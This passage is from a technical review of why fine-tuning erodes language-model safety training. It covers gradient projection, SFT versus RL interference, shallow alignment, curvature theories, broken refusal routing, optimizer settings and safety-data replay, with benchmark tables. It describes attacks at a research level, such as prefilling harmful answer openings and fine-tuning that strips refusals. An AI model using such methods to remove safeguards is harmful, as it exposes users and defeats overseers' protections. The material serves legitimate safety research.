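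This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A matrix that takes 4,096 inputs can have as many as 4,096 of these directions, and a capability may depend on directions outside the top eight. The comparison also doesn't show that the angle causes the difference in damage.

LoRA doesn't reliably protect capability either. Cai and colleagues used it for all their training, including the run in which Llama's mathematics score fell from 87.4 to 20.8. Their data, rank and choice of matrices differed from those in the earlier study, so LoRA's benefit seems to depend on details that neither study tested separately.

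### Protecting capability during later safety training

When safety training comes after capability training, a developer can also specify which abilities to protect. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). They choose small reference datasets for general abilities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and compute the gradient $g^{(i)}$ of the loss on each dataset $i$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes reference loss $i$ by about $g^{(i)}\cdot\Delta\theta$. To keep all the reference losses constant, the change must therefore be perpendicular to every reference gradient.

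The method converts the reference gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtracts their part of the safety gradient:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^\top g_{\text{safe}}).$$

With the earlier task gradient $(4,2)$ as the only reference, OGPSA changes the safety gradient $(-2,1)$ to $(-0.8,1.6)$, the same vector that PCGrad produces. But PCGrad leaves gradients unchanged when they do not conflict, while OGPSA also removes any part of the safety update that would improve a reference loss. OGPSA is not designed to learn the general tasks. Among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged for a small step, the projected one lowers the safety loss fastest.

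The reference gradients change as the weights move, so OGPSA recomputes them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization (DPO). In one DPO test on Qwen2.5-7B, projection with regularly updated gradients raised the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 1.57% to 3.35%. When the gradients were not updated, the score was 1.50%, no better than without projection.

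The table shows scores after SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures safety, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Method | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| | full fine-tuning | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
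| | LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| | general data mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| | OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | before safety training | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| | full fine-tuning | 99.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| | LoRA | 99.9 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 16.8 |
| | general data mixed in | 75.7 | 4.1 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| | OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

OGPSA kept almost all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions and part of Llama's, while retaining most of the safety gain. But Qwen's MMLU score ended slightly lower than with full fine-tuning. LoRA did worst on all three measures of ability, which is further evidence that its earlier success depended on the setting.

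Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 33.0% for Llama with OGPSA, against 19.7% with full fine-tuning. Recalculating the figure from their results shows that it is the mean percentage change over ten benchmarks. A rise in the SimpleQA score from 1.90% to 3.28% counts as a 73% gain, so the individual benchmark scores are a better guide.

Protection also depends on the choice of references. In the DPO test, a helpfulness reference alone raised SimpleQA only to 1.94%, while a truthfulness reference raised it to 3.17%. A developer who leaves code or a minority language out of the references cannot be sure the model will keep those abilities. In an SFT comparison, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, while full fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

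### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The choice of training objective may also affect task interference. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code, one after another. Its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 9% after staged SFT but rose to 43% after staged reinforcement learning (RL). Across the four tasks, staged SFT reduced accuracy by an average of 23.1% relative to the starting model, although logic alone accounted for about three quarters of that average. SFT on a mixture of all four datasets improved accuracy on every task, so the damage came from training in sequence.

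Their explanation starts from the gradients. An SFT update follows $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the fixed training answer to request $x$. In the RL algorithm they analyse, GRPO, the model generates a group of $G$ answers, called *rollouts*, and a program scores each one. The update follows

$$g_{\text{RL}} = \frac1G\sum_{k=1}^G A_k S_k, \qquad S_k = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_k\mid x), \qquad A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

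where $r_k$ is the score of rollout $k$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The $A_k$ sum to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the rollouts share cancels out.

Suppose two rollouts have $S_1 = (10,1)$ and $S_2 = (10,-1)$, and only the first is correct. Then $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = -1$, and the RL gradient is $\tfrac12[(10,1)-(10,-1)] = (0,1)$. SFT on the first answer would use the whole vector $(10,1)$, which is about ten times as long.

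Zhu and colleagues use this cancellation to bound the expected dot product $I$ between the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$|I_{\text{SFT}}| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |I_{\text{RL}}| \le V_i V_j.$$

Here $M_i$ bounds the typical length (norm) of the supervised gradients for task $i$, and $V_i$ bounds how much the gradients of rollouts for the same prompt vary around their mean. The researchers therefore call interference *norm-limited* in SFT and *variance-limited* in RL. They measured a length of about 7.1 for supervised gradients and a variation of about 0.01 between rollouts.

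The bounds limit the size of the dot product but not its sign, so two tasks with a high bound could help each other or conflict. A tiny dot product can also come from tiny gradients that point in conflicting directions. The measured cosines between tasks, around 0.1 for supervised gradients and 0.001 for RL gradients, are therefore better evidence that the directions differ.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, reached a similar conclusion by merging models. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then combined the weights of two copies at a time. With a merging method called TIES, performance fell by an average of 19% for SFT models and 7.1% for RL models. With simple averaging, the losses were closer, at 22% and 17%.

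They attribute part of the difference to training on the model's own answers. For mathematics, the total weight change had a length of 6.50 with ordinary SFT, 2.36 with SFT on answers selected from the model's own output, and 0.78 with RL. RL updates also shrink as a model masters a task. If every rollout is correct, no answer scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. SFT keeps training on its fixed answers even then.

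Neither study included a safety task. Ren and colleagues used five tasks, all with answers that a program can check, and Zhu and colleagues tested only reasoning. Their results do not show that RL would reduce conflict between refusals and capability, or that refusals learned through RL would survive later fine-tuning better.

### What one step can predict

Conflicting gradients often don't make results worse, though projection methods assume they do. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared the cosine between two tasks' gradients with the benefit or harm from a training step on both, and found no strong correlation. Harm could be greater when the gradients agreed closely. The weight on the second task strongly affected the outcome.

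Conflict can also disappear during training. Suppose the task loss is $\tfrac12(x+2y)^2$ and the safety loss is $\tfrac12(2x+y)^2$. At the point $(1,-1)$ the gradients are $(-1,-2)$ and $(2,1)$, with a dot product of $-4$. Both losses are zero at the origin, and one gradient descent step of size 1 on their sum reaches it. Ordinary training therefore resolves the initial conflict, which doesn't reflect a lasting trade-off. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) gives a one-parameter example in which the cosine similarity between the gradients is 1 at one point and −1 at another.

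Safety data usually contains different requests from the task data, which makes conflict between their gradients harder to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradient conflict reveals how tasks are related only if their training examples overlap by at least about 30%. Otherwise, the gradients may differ simply because the inputs do. If the argument applies to language models, a negative cosine between the gradients for refusals and mathematics problems could partly reflect differences in subject and format.

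A lack of conflict does not guarantee safety either. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of about zero on benign data, but benign fine-tuning has weakened refusals in many other experiments. The dot product describes only an infinitesimal step. Over a longer step, the curvature of the safety loss can raise that loss even if the gradients start out perpendicular. A developer who uses projection therefore still has to measure ASR, over-refusal and capability after the full training run.

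## Why benign fine-tuning erodes safety

Gradient conflict alone cannot explain why harmless data weakens refusals. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that fulfilled none of 330 harmful test requests and fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca. With randomly chosen examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose to 83.0%. When they instead avoided conflict by choosing the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful training data, ASR still rose to 54.2%.

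Researchers have proposed several other explanations. They are not mutually exclusive, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens during benign fine-tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow alignment | The model stops opening its answers with a refusal | Supplying a refusal opening restores much of the lost safety |
| Elasticity | The model reverts towards its much larger pretraining dataset | Safety erodes faster when pretraining data outweighs alignment data by more |
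| Curvature | Training gradually turns towards weights on which refusals depend | Safety erodes slowly at first, then quickly |
| Broken routing | The model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them | A few safety examples restore refusals |
| Optimizer settings | Large or noisy updates move the weights further than the task requires | Gentler training teaches the task with less erosion |

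### Shallow alignment

Most refusals begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", which opened 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens. The paper calls alignment *shallow* if the aligned model differs from the pretrained model mostly over the first few tokens of an answer.

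Starting with a refusal phrase can be enough to make a pretrained model answer safely, even without safety training. When every answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining text rarely follows a refusal with the refused information, so the models had already learned to continue such an opening safely.

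The researchers then measured how much alignment had changed each position in a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The divergence was much larger at the first few positions than later on. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the aligned models' ASR rose from near zero to over 50%.

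Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to change the later tokens in its answers. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful content, and a model that always refuses during reinforcement learning never receives a penalty for how it would continue a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both mainly change the early tokens. Once an answer has begun, a pretrained model already predicts its continuation well, so the later tokens produce little gradient.

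Everyday instruction data rarely contains refusals, so fine-tuning on it could make a model less likely to open its answers to harmful requests with one. Suppose a model opens 99% of these answers with a refusal, and gives harmful content in 2% of those answers and 60% of the others. Its ASR is then 2.6%. If fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that open with a refusal to 40%, ASR could rise to 36.8% even if the model continued each kind of opening exactly as before.

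Qi and colleagues observed this kind of change while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. A training objective that limited changes to those tokens made the model more resistant. But harmful examples directly train a model to answer requests it used to refuse, so this is weaker evidence about benign data.

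Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning two safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, then making each begin its answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version trained on 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version trained on 256. Losing the refusal phrase therefore explains nearly all the erosion in the first version, but leaves much of it unexplained in the second.

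*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a way to avoid shallow alignment by training a model to assess the user's intent before it commits to a decision. The resulting change is spread across the whole assessment and peaks near the decision, so the alignment no longer depends on a few opening words. But this doesn't show that the new behaviour would survive fine-tuning any better.

### Elasticity and the size of the datasets

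*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because pretraining used much more data than later training. The paper calls this tendency *elasticity*.

The argument treats a language model as a data compressor. A good compression scheme gives short codes to likely text. A token with probability $p$ needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a token with probability 1/8 needs three. The average code length is the usual training loss in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it better.

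Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible answer, and they assume that a model of limited size can learn only the upper levels. If a model trains on several datasets $D_i$ together, the probability it gives an answer is the average of the datasets' probabilities, weighted by size:

$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the later fine-tuning data. The theorem uses the ratios $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. Writing $R_i$ for the normalised compression rate of dataset $i$, it states that

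$$\frac{dR_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{dR_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{dR_1}{dl} > 0, \quad \frac{dR_2}{dl} > 0,$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues interpret this to mean that later data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 20 million tokens of alignment data, $k$ would be 100,000. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, of which the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

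The theorem's signs are wrong, however. Let $X_i$ be an answer's probability in dataset $i$ divided by the average probability of an answer, so that its mean is 1. Ji and colleagues' definition of $R_i$ amounts to the mean of $X_i \log X$, where $X = (kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3)/(k+1+l)$. A higher $R_i$ therefore means a better fit. At $l=0$, its derivative is

$$\frac{dR_i}{dl} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{X_i X_3}{kX_1+X_2}\right] - \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

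Multiplying the equation for $i=1$ by $k$ and adding the equation for $i=2$ gives

$$k\,\frac{dR_1}{dl} + \frac{dR_2}{dl} = \mathbb{E}[X_3] - 1 = 0.$$

The two derivatives therefore cannot both be positive. When the datasets are independent, as the theorem assumes, adding later data slightly worsens the fit to the pretraining data and improves the fit to the alignment data. The published proof reaches a different result because it drops $X_2$ from the denominator when calculating $dR_1/dl$, although that term is as large as the result. The factor of $k$ is correct, but the direction is the opposite of what elasticity requires.

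The formula describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas later fine-tuning normally uses only the new dataset. The proof also assumes that answer probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues acknowledge as the theory's main limitation.

The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments. In the first set, Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning run into three parts and saved the model after each. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 versus 0.1721). They conclude that returning to earlier behaviour is easier than moving away from it. But a lower loss could also mean that the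 earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

In the second set, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe before the decline levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative film reviews before positive ones, so it isn't specific to safety.

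The unsafe examples were designed to oppose the earlier training, so these results may not apply to benign data. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, where Llama-2-7B models previously trained on more safety examples remained safer.

### Curvature and the quartic law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, try to explain how training can damage safety even if its first step leaves safety unchanged. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to ideal safe answers,

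$$u(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

If $\theta^*$ are the weights before later fine-tuning, the safety loss is $\Delta u = u(\theta^*) - u(\theta)$.

The main assumption is that the aligned model is optimal, meaning that it already gives every safe answer exactly its ideal probability. No small change in the weights can then improve safety, so the loss has no linear term. Writing $\Delta\theta = \theta - \theta^*$, what remains is

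$$\Delta u = \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta + O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, the average of $ss^\top$ over the model's answers, where $s = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ at $\theta^*$. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the model's answers change when the weights move in the corresponding direction. The theory assumes that a few *sensitive directions* have large eigenvalues, all at least $\lambda$, and that the rest matter very little. Moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along the sensitive directions then changes the model's answers by a KL divergence of at least about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$.

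A random update to a large model would almost entirely miss these directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, only about one eight-millionth of the update's squared length would lie along them. Springer and colleagues argue that real training can still reach them because the task gradient changes direction as the weights change.

Let $g$ be the task gradient at $\theta^*$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. If training takes very small steps and $t$ is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by their size), the weights move by

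$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term is the initial direction of training, and the second describes how the path bends. Let $P$ keep only the part of a movement that lies along the sensitive directions. Two further conditions complete the theory:

- The initial gradient almost misses the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
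- The path bends towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

Applying $F^{1/2}P$ to the movement gives

$$\big\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\big\| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Movement along the sensitive directions thus grows at least as $t^2$ once the middle term is negligible. Since the safety loss is half the square of this movement, it should grow at least as $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Springer and colleagues call this the *quartic law*. Their statement of it includes an extra factor of $\lambda$, but $\gamma$ already accounts for the curvature.

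An example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows the mechanism. Let the task loss be $-x-2xy$ and the safety loss be $10y^2$, with training starting at $x=y=0$. The first step changes only $x$, which does not affect the safety loss. But as $x$ grows, the task gradient also changes $y$. Early in training, $y$ is about $t^2$ after time $t$, so the safety loss is about $10t^4$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by roughly 16.

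The published proof has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of up to order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$. The weights as a whole move a distance of order $t$, so this error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. Changing the safety loss in the example to $10(y-x^2)^2$ shows that the gap matters. This loss has the same minimum and curvature at the start, so the theory's conditions still hold.

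| Training time $t$ | $y$ | Safety loss $10y^2$ | Safety loss $10(y-x^2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |
| 0.4 | 0.169 | 0.28 | 0.008 |

With the second loss, safety stays almost perfect along the curve $y=x^2$, and training nearly follows that curve. The loss grows as $t^8$, much more slowly than the supposed minimum rate. The quartic law holds when the quadratic approximation is accurate enough, but the stated conditions don't guarantee that accuracy, so erosion isn't "structurally inevitable", contrary to the paper's description.

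The optimality assumption is also unrealistic, because aligned models still fulfil some harmful requests. If a model isn't optimal, later training could improve its safety from the first step. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, but it takes the quadratic lower bound as given.

Their experiments test parts of the theory. Using gradients from 100 safe answers, they found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature in each part of the network. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration was unavoidable.

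They also calculated an *overlap score*, which estimates how far fine-tuning moved the weights along sensitive directions. When they updated all the weights, the score generally separated benign datasets from those that made models more harmful. It failed for one set of Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected as especially damaging, and it showed no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA. The score also requires the weight changes from a completed training run, so it can't identify a dangerous dataset beforehand.

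Erosion varied widely between models. After full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems, the average harmfulness score, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for a small Qwen model but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for a small Llama model. The researchers didn't measure how safety loss grew over time, so they did not test the $t^4$ rate itself.

### Does the model still recognise harmful requests?

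Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of harmful requests largely intact but breaks the *routing* that turns this representation into a refusal. They fine-tuned several aligned models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. "Extra safety SFT" means additional training on 10,000 safety examples.

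| Starting model | Fine-tuning method | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with DPO | not stated | 0% | 66.96% | 67.88% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 with extra safety SFT | all weights | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| | LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
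| Qwen2.5 with extra safety SFT | all weights | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| | LoRA | 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

For the DPO-aligned model, 50 times as much data raised ASR by less than one percentage point, so almost all the erosion had already occurred with the smaller dataset. This result also shows that the erosion isn't confined to models aligned with SFT.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after 100 examples as mild. That is fair for Qwen, but Llama lost 16 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had damaged Llama's general ability as well as its refusals.

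The evidence for broken routing comes from the SFT-aligned Llama model. The researchers used a *logit lens*, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. After benign fine-tuning, the scores for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher. The model therefore still had a tendency to refuse, but it was too weak to determine the answer.

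They then copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's state at the first answer token restored 96.9% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. This doesn't show that the damage is in the final layer, because the model calculates its token scores directly from that state. Copying it would restore most of the difference even if the damage had occurred in a much earlier layer.

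The researchers also estimated the Fisher information of refusals before and after fine-tuning. Its largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They see this increase in curvature as a cause of the failure, but it could also be a result. Their estimate averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and these gradients grow as refusals become less likely. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. It rises from 0.0001 at $p=0.99$ to 0.36 at $p=0.4$, regardless of why refusals became less likely. But this effect alone wouldn't explain why the increase was confined to the last layers.

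The speed of recovery also supports the routing account. Ten safety examples reduced ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model probably couldn't learn to recognise so many kinds of harmful request from ten examples. But the pretrained models in Qi and colleagues' experiments also became much safer when given only the opening of a refusal, so the ability to recognise harm may come from pretraining rather than from alignment that survived fine-tuning. Training an unaligned model on the same ten examples would help distinguish these possibilities. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal after recovery, and ten refusals might have taught the models to refuse too much.

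*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning doesn't erase safety behaviour. It reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content across fine-tuning methods. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sharp change in curvature causes the erosion, although the two studies may measure different aspects of the geometry.

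### Optimizer settings

Some erosion may result from training too aggressively. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update. Better settings reduced ASR from 15.96% to 4.62% with a similar score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. They trained for more epochs where necessary, so that the model didn't just learn less from gentler updates.

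One proposed explanation is that an aligned model lies in a "safety basin", a region of weights where refusals remain reliable. Fine-tuning with small batches and high learning rates can push the model out of this region. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed high regardless of training length. At $2\times10^{-5}$, ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, while the MT-Bench score stayed level or improved.

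Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a moving average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the average starts at the aligned model, that model still makes up $\eta^t$ of the average after $t$ steps. With $\eta=0.99$, this is 37% after 100 steps. Without any safety data, the averaged model had an ASR of about 2.7%.

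The choice of data made an even larger difference than these settings:

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | MT-Bench score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 15.96% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Orca | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0% |
| Orca | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.19% |

Fine-tuning on Orca taught the model to follow instructions at least as well as fine-tuning on Alpaca did, but caused almost no safety erosion. Orca also resembled a safety dataset slightly more than the other datasets did. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more erosion when the later task resembled the safety data. Kim and colleagues caution that even Orca's similarity was very low and probably can't explain the result.

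Their main ASR figures come from a search for refusal phrases, so they measure whether models still used such phrases, not how harmful the answers were. Gentle training settings don't always prevent safety erosion. *DataRx* reports that Mistral, which had the weakest safety of three models before fine-tuning, lost a substantial amount of safety at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The 2023 experiments used the same rate and a large batch size, yet the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat rose to 16.1% after training on Alpaca.

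Aggressive settings may have exaggerated the erosion in other studies. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 20, and the large fall in Llama's MMLU score suggests these settings were too aggressive. Springer and colleagues used learning rates of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. Neither study shows how much safety the models would have lost with settings tuned for the new task.

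### Comparing models that have learned equally well

A lower learning rate can also protect safety because the model learns less from fine-tuning. In *DataRx*, raising the rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-4}$ made fine-tuning erode safety much more, but it also improved accuracy on most tasks. A developer who needs that accuracy can't dismiss the extra erosion as the result of a badly chosen learning rate.

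Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings by performance on the new task before comparing safety. They illustrate why with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts LoRA's weight changes towards the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned original. The table compares the most accurate ordinary LoRA model with two SafeLoRA models, all based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

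| Task | Model | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Science questions | LoRA, most accurate | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

In mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA model had learned little, since the original model already scored 45.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA model is a fairer comparison, and its share of harmful answers was roughly half that of LoRA at almost the same accuracy. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was both less accurate and more harmful than the LoRA model, which a comparison of only the safest models would not have shown.

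A safety classifier can mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones, so safety comparisons can mislead even when models are equally accurate on the new task. To detect incoherent answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. A developer should read any replies with high perplexity before concluding that safety has eroded.

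Fine-tuning can also reduce both refusals and harmful answers. As the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, it generally complied with harmful requests more often, but fewer of its answers counted as harmful. Shallow alignment and broken routing both predict fewer refusals, so a test of either explanation has to measure refusals directly as well as harm in the answers.

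## Mixing safety data into later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning only on a new task includes no safety data. A company can avoid this through *replay*, mixing examples of earlier behaviour into later training so that the model retains that behaviour. Replay can almost eliminate harmful answers, but its side effects depend heavily on which examples the company replays and what it trains the model to learn from them.

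### The replay loop

Replay changes an ordinary training run only slightly:

1. Choose a *buffer*, a small fixed set of safety examples.
2. Shuffle the buffer into the data for the new task.
3. For each batch, compute one loss on the task examples and another on the replayed examples.
4. Add the losses and update the weights.

In *supervised replay*, the model trains on a written answer to each replayed request, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *distillation*, it learns to reproduce the original model's *logits*, the scores for every possible next token before their conversion to probabilities. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two separately and together, using the loss

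$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{written}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}}, \qquad L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\big(z_\theta(t,v)-z_0(t,v)\big)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{written}}$ is the usual SFT loss on the written answers. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $z_\theta(t,v)$ is the current model's logit for token $v$ at position $t$, and $z_0(t,v)$ is the original model's. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives four combinations.

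The two replay losses differ most when the original model was unreliable. Suppose it began its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 60% of the time, and task training has lowered this to 30%. The loss on the first token of a written refusal is 1.20 at 30% and 0.51 at 60%, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. The matching loss is zero when the logits return to their original values, at 60%, so it does not train the model to become safer than it originally was.

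Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed a buffer of 500 safety examples from WildJailbreak with 5,000 examples of each new task, so safety data made up 9.1% of each mix. The buffer contained 350 harmful requests with refusals, which made up 6.4% of the mix, and 150 harmless requests in jailbreak-like wording with helpful answers. They kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered.

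The written answers had more influence than these shares suggest, because the software averaged the task and replay losses separately within each minibatch. One replayed example therefore counted as much as 15 task examples in the same minibatch combined. With 16 examples per minibatch, about 78% of minibatches would contain a replayed example, which gives the written answers an average penalty weight of about 0.78. If the software split each batch of 16 into minibatches of 4, the weight would be about 0.32. Ordinary mixing at a 9.1% share gives a weight of only 0.1, and would need a share of 44% to reach 0.78 or 24% to reach 0.32.

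### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code generation, German-language summarisation and science questions, one task after another. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on 240 plainly worded harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Before fine-tuning, ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. The table shows ASR after each task without replay.

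| Order of tasks | Mistral, after task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Llama, after task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
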